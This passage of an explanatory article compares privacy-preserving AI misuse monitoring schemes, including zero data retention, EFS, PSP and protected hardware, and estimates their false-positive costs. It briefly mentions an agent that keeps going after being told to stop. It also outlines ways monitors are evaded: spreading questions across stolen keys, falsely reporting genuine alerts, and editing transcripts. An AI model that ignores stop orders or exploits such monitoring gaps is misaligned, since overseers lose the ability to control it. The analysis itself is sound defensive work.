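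The companies have described in reasonable detail where the text is stored and what the alerts contain, and customers can confirm some of this from their own storage and key logs. The companies have not published how many attacks the systems catch or how many harmless customers they flag. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given little detail on how it would handle false positives. There is therefore no public evidence yet that either system detects misuse as well as a provider that can read the text does.

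### Which failures each design can catch

Software reads the text in all four designs, so each can run a classifier. Their other capabilities depend on whether the text is kept and who can read it.

| Failure | ZDR with a check on each request | EFS or PSP | Protected hardware that deletes each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous answer in one conversation | Detectable if a classifier recognises it, usually with no text left to study | Detectable in the same way, and the customer has the text | Detectable if a log field covers it, with no text left to study |
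| Slight worsening across many conversations | Visible in totals if the provider already measures it | Visible in totals, and software could apply a new measure to stored text | Visible in totals if a log field measures it |
| Harm visible only across sessions | Visible only through surviving labels | Detectable within one customer's recent records | Usually invisible |
| Misbehaviour in a long agent task | Detectable while each request includes the whole task | Detectable across separate requests | Detectable while each request includes the whole task |

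Under zero data retention, a provider can often still check an agent's earlier instructions and actions, because the agent usually resends the task's full history with each request. The check loses some of that context if the agent's software shortens the history or gives part of the work to a sub-agent, whose requests arrive separately. OpenAI gives the example of a system that continues after someone tells it to stop. A check on each request could catch this if the order to stop is still in the history.

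To detect a slight worsening, the provider could have a classifier count wrong drug doses and receive only the total, with differential privacy if it wants a formal privacy guarantee. But someone has to check the classifier's verdicts against real answers to know whether the total is accurate. If the hospital's doctors begin to use new abbreviations, the classifier may mistake correct doses for wrong ones, and the total could rise even though the system hasn't become less accurate.

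EFS and PSP can find harm across sessions only if the software can analyse the sessions together. Suppose a thief has keys from two hospitals and sends Monday's question with one key and Saturday's with the other. If the software scans each hospital's storage separately, it cannot connect the two questions. The provider could compare alerts from different customers, but each question alone might not be suspicious enough to trigger one.

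The same division makes rare failures harder to recognise. If the ten million daily conversations were spread evenly across 10,000 businesses, each business would have 1,000 conversations a day and receive a dangerous answer about once in 1,000 days. A business that noticed one could easily dismiss it as a one-off. The detector assumed earlier would send the provider about nine genuine alerts a day among 10,000 false ones. Someone who read those nine conversations might notice that the same odd phrase had triggered every dangerous answer, but a list of categories and severities wouldn't show that.

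### When the customer has to investigate

An alert's category and severity can be enough for the provider to act on persistent, familiar misuse. Suppose the provider suspends any account with at least five alerts in a month. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an honest account that sends 1,000 requests a month gets one false alert on average, while an account that sends 50 malicious requests would get about 45 alerts. The rule would still suspend about 37 of every 10,000 such honest accounts each month, and it would suspend security companies far more often because their work involves asking suspicious questions. It would also miss an attacker who needed only one dangerous answer.

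The provider can't tell from the signals alone which suspended accounts belong to honest users. OpenAI says customers can investigate alerts with their own records and share what is relevant. This should work well for a stolen key or a misbehaving agent, since the customer is the victim and knows which employees were at work. Hospitals also have staff who are already allowed to read patients' information.

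The arrangement works badly if the customer is the abuser. A front company that uses the model to plan attacks won't investigate itself, and it can report every alert as a false alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 alerts are genuine, and abusive customers caused 40 of those. If everyone else reports honestly, the provider will hear that 60 were genuine and estimate that 6% of alerts are correct instead of 10%. If it then trains its detector on these reports, the detector will learn not to flag the abusers' requests.

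An abusive customer could also send edited transcripts with its appeal. The provider could detect this by storing a hash of each transcript and checking that the text it later receives matches. Anthropic already stores hashed representations of prompts temporarily for zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers who turn on caching, though it does this for speed. The provider couldn't use a hash to recover a transcript that the customer refuses to share.

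Honest customers may not have the staff to review alerts. If the hospital sends 50,000 requests a day and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, its team will have 50 false alerts to review. At ten minutes each, that takes more than eight hours a day. A small clinic with 1,000 requests a day would have only one false alert, but might employ nobody who could judge it. Anthropic's September announcement made fully automated review optional, so the clinic might be able to let Anthropic's staff review its alerts, but it would then give up the privacy that EFS is meant to protect.

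Investigating a bug is harder still, because the provider's engineers need the exact prompt. A hospital may not be allowed to send them a patient's record, but it could replace the patient's details with invented ones, check that the model still fails, and send that version. This wouldn't have helped much with Anthropic's compiler bug in 2025, because the same prompt could fail on one request and work on the next.

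The provider also can't browse customers' records for failures that nobody has thought of. If PSP had no category for calculator hacking, OpenAI would receive no signal about it. Someone would first have to discover the behaviour another way, such as through a customer's complaint or an internal test. A new detector could then search the text that customers still held, which would be impossible under ordinary ZDR.

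Evidence of new failures could also come from consumer chats, which neither business scheme covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says that data settings for consumer ChatGPT plans stay as they are. Anthropic already retained consumers' conversations before its 30-day rule. Both companies can therefore still study these chats for new failures, within their own privacy rules, and businesses benefit when a fix applies to them too. Consumer chats won't reveal a failure that happens only when an agent works in a hospital's records system, because consumers don't use those systems.
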